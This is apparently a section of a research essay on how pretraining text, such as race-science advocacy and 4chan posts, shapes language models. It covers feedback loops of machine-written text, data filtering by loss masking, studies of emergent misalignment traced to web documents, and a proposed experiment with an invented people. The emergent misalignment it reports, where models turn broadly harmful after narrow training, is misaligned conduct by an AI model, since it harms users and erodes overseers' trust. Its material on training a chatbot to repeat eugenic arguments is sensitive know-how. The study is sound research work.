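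Whether such a loop makes a claim more common depends on how the model treats it. Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the claim's share of human-written text, *m* the share of each new corpus that earlier models wrote, and *k* the claim's frequency in that machine-written text, after filtering, relative to its frequency in the corpus the model learned from. Then the share in the next corpus is

*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − *m*)*s*<sub>0</sub> + *mk* *s*<sub>*t*</sub>

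If *mk* is below 1, the share settles at

*s*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *m*) / (1 − *mk*)

Suppose that a fifth of each new corpus is machine-written, and let *k* be how often models repeat the claim relative to how often it appears in their training data. If *k* is 1, the claim's share of the corpus never changes. If *k* is 0.5, its share falls by about 11%, and if *k* is 3, its share doubles.

Nobody has measured *k* for race science. Post-training should lower it for most chatbots, which tend to avoid or criticise the subject. But the share of citations going to websites of very low credibility was three times as high in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, so a model with different instructions can raise *k*. Filters that favour encyclopedic prose would also raise it.

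### Adding 4chan to a cleaner corpus

To learn what a kind of text does to a model, researchers have to train models with and without it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did this with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, keeping the amount of C4 fixed and increasing the share of 4chan posts from one version to the next, up to 25% of the data. They trained each version twice.

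The base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan in their training data rose. But they also became better at recognising toxic statements, and their toxicity was easier to remove. The researchers found directions in the models' internal activations that corresponded to toxicity and pushed the activations away from them as the models wrote. With this treatment, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan wrote less toxic text than models trained on C4 alone. This advantage shrank at higher shares of 4chan.

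Li and colleagues explain this by how tightly the model ties one concept to others. If a unit vector *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction that represents concept *i*, they define its entanglement as

ℰ<sub>*i*</sub> = max<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> |*v*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v*<sub>*j*</sub>|

A concept's entanglement is the size of its overlap with the most similar other concept, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. In a toy model, a rare concept overlapped heavily with others until researchers gave the model more examples of it. Pushing a model away from a heavily entangled concept also damages the concepts that overlap with it.

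This is a serious argument against simply deleting all harmful text, and it might apply to Durnford. A model that had never been trained on a eugenic essay could be worse at recognising one. The opposite worry is that advocacy in scholarly prose is inherently hard to separate from scholarship. If the nearest concept to "eugenic essay" is "academic essay about schools", suppressing the first could harm the second, and training on more eugenic essays alone might not separate them. Adding histories and critiques might, because they use the same vocabulary but take the opposite stance.

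The experiment can't settle this, because it varied only forum posts. The researchers describe C4 as clean, but it contains a good deal of VDARE. Every version of the model trained on the same C4, so all of them could have learned from calm advocacy. The researchers also adopted Perspective's definition of toxicity, which is mainly about rudeness.

### Masking the flagged documents

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closer to the decision a developer actually faces, because one of its models learned from a filtered version of the same corpus. The main experiment trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. In the filtered version, documents with a SafeLM score of 3 or more stayed in place, but the training ignored the model's errors on them. In symbols, training minimised

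−Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *w*<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub><*t*</sub>)

where *w*<sub>*t*</sub> is 0 for every token of a flagged document and 1 for the rest. This kept the order of the data identical, so the two models differed only in whether they learned to predict the flagged 5.5% of tokens.

After the same post-training, all the models faced dilemmas that set one value against another, such as truthfulness against care. Learning and creativity ranked highest whether or not the training data had been filtered. Truthfulness and justice came first only in models that had trained from the start on short first-person comments that another model had written about the documents, based on a list of principles.

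This result is hard to interpret for race science. The audit of SafeLM's flags found that many were mistakes, so the filter removed a lot of harmless text, and it may have kept most calm advocacy. The dilemmas also weren't about ethnic groups.

Another result from the same work is more relevant to Durnford, because it shows that a chatbot can express something it saw only in pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular principle. The model that had seen the principle in pretraining still cited it, on average at 21% of the normal rate, while the model that hadn't seen it never did. The conditions for this were unusually favourable. The comments appeared in about a tenth of all documents, and each followed a special marker that also introduced the chatbot's answers, whereas nothing marks Durnford's essay as the chatbot's own opinion.

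### Tracing misaligned behaviour to web pages

Some researchers start from a model's bad behaviour and look for the training text that caused it. Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to become broadly harmful after further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as unsafe medical advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced it in four open models and identified internal features that grew stronger. Amplifying one of these features was enough to make 62% of the answers from Google's Gemma 3 misaligned.

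They then ran a million web documents through the models to see which activated such features most. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and many blog and opinion posts on political or moral subjects. The last group could include essays like Winegard's, but the researchers don't report race science as a category. Durnford, who wishes the Orveth well, is also quite unlike a villain who enjoys cruelty.

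Further training on these documents mostly did not make the models misaligned. The highest misalignment rate with human-written text was 4.6%, and a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Gemma 3 reached 10.4% and stayed coherent when trained on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the documents as inspiration. Questions and answers based on random documents produced 4.0%, which suggests that both the content of the documents and the form of the text mattered.

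If that holds for advocacy, the essay may be less dangerous than a question-and-answer version of it. A developer who has a model turn web pages into questions and answers could train a chatbot to repeat Durnford's recommendation. This is an inference, because Vetter and colleagues worked with finished chatbots and a small amount of further training. They note that it was beyond their budget to run the direct test of adding or removing such documents during pretraining. They also can't tell whether the documents they found were in the four models' training data, which is not public.

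### The missing experiment

The direct way to test what models learn from advocacy would be to train several of them on corpora that differ only in this kind of text. Using an invented people, such as the Orveth, would keep other text from confounding the comparison, because nothing else in the corpus would mention them. Every corpus would include the same 1,000 neutral pages about Orveth food, geography and language, plus material that differs from one corpus to the next.

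| Version | Added to the neutral pages |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Scholarly advocacy | 200 essays like Durnford's |
| Plain advocacy | The same 200 arguments in everyday language |
| Critical history | 200 histories and critiques of the essays |
| Both sides | The 200 scholarly essays and the 200 histories |

Masking would keep the data in the same order, as in the filtered model above. Two hundred essays of about 8,000 tokens each total 1.6 million tokens, or 0.008% of a 20-billion-token corpus, which is close to the rate of one in 10,000 used in earlier examples. If the first round showed nothing, a second round with ten times as many essays would help.

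The plain version would show whether a model learns more from an argument in scholarly prose than from the same argument in plain prose. The version with both sides is the most realistic, since developers rarely have text from only one side.

Researchers should test each model before and after post-training. A base model doesn't answer questions reliably, but they can compare the probabilities it gives to two endings of a sentence such as "Orveth pupils do badly at school because of":

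belief score = log *P*("heredity") − log *P*("the language of the lessons")

If *D* is the difference in this score between the advocacy version and the baseline, then *D*<sub>after</sub> / *D*<sub>before</sub> is the share of the effect that remains after post-training. A ratio near zero would mean post-training had removed the stated belief.

It might not have removed everything else. A chatbot can deny that the Orveth are inferior and still give worse advice about them, so a second test would ask for help with a practical problem, such as how a province should spend less on failing schools. A third would submit identical applications for a job or a flat and change only the applicant's group. The results of Li and colleagues suggest a fourth, which would ask the model to find the flaw in a eugenic essay about a different group. If the advocacy versions did better at this, deleting the essays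 would make models worse at finding such flaws. People should read a good sample of the answers, given how far Kocur's five judges disagreed.

Two models trained on the same data still differ by chance. If their test scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability takes about seven runs of each of the five versions, or 35 in all. Li and colleagues trained each of their models within 12 hours on 16 processors. At that rate, the 35 runs would take at most about 6,700 processor-hours, which a well-funded university group could afford.

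Using an invented people would probably exaggerate the effect, because a real corpus contains much other writing about any real group. A follow-up could mask essays about real groups in an ordinary corpus, though the researchers would first have to find them. Using small models could understate the effect, since Durnford's essays might influence larger models even if they had no effect on one-billion-parameter models. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, adding comments from the start of training reduced risky choices by about 2 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 18 points in a 3-billion-parameter model, which also trained on five times as much text.
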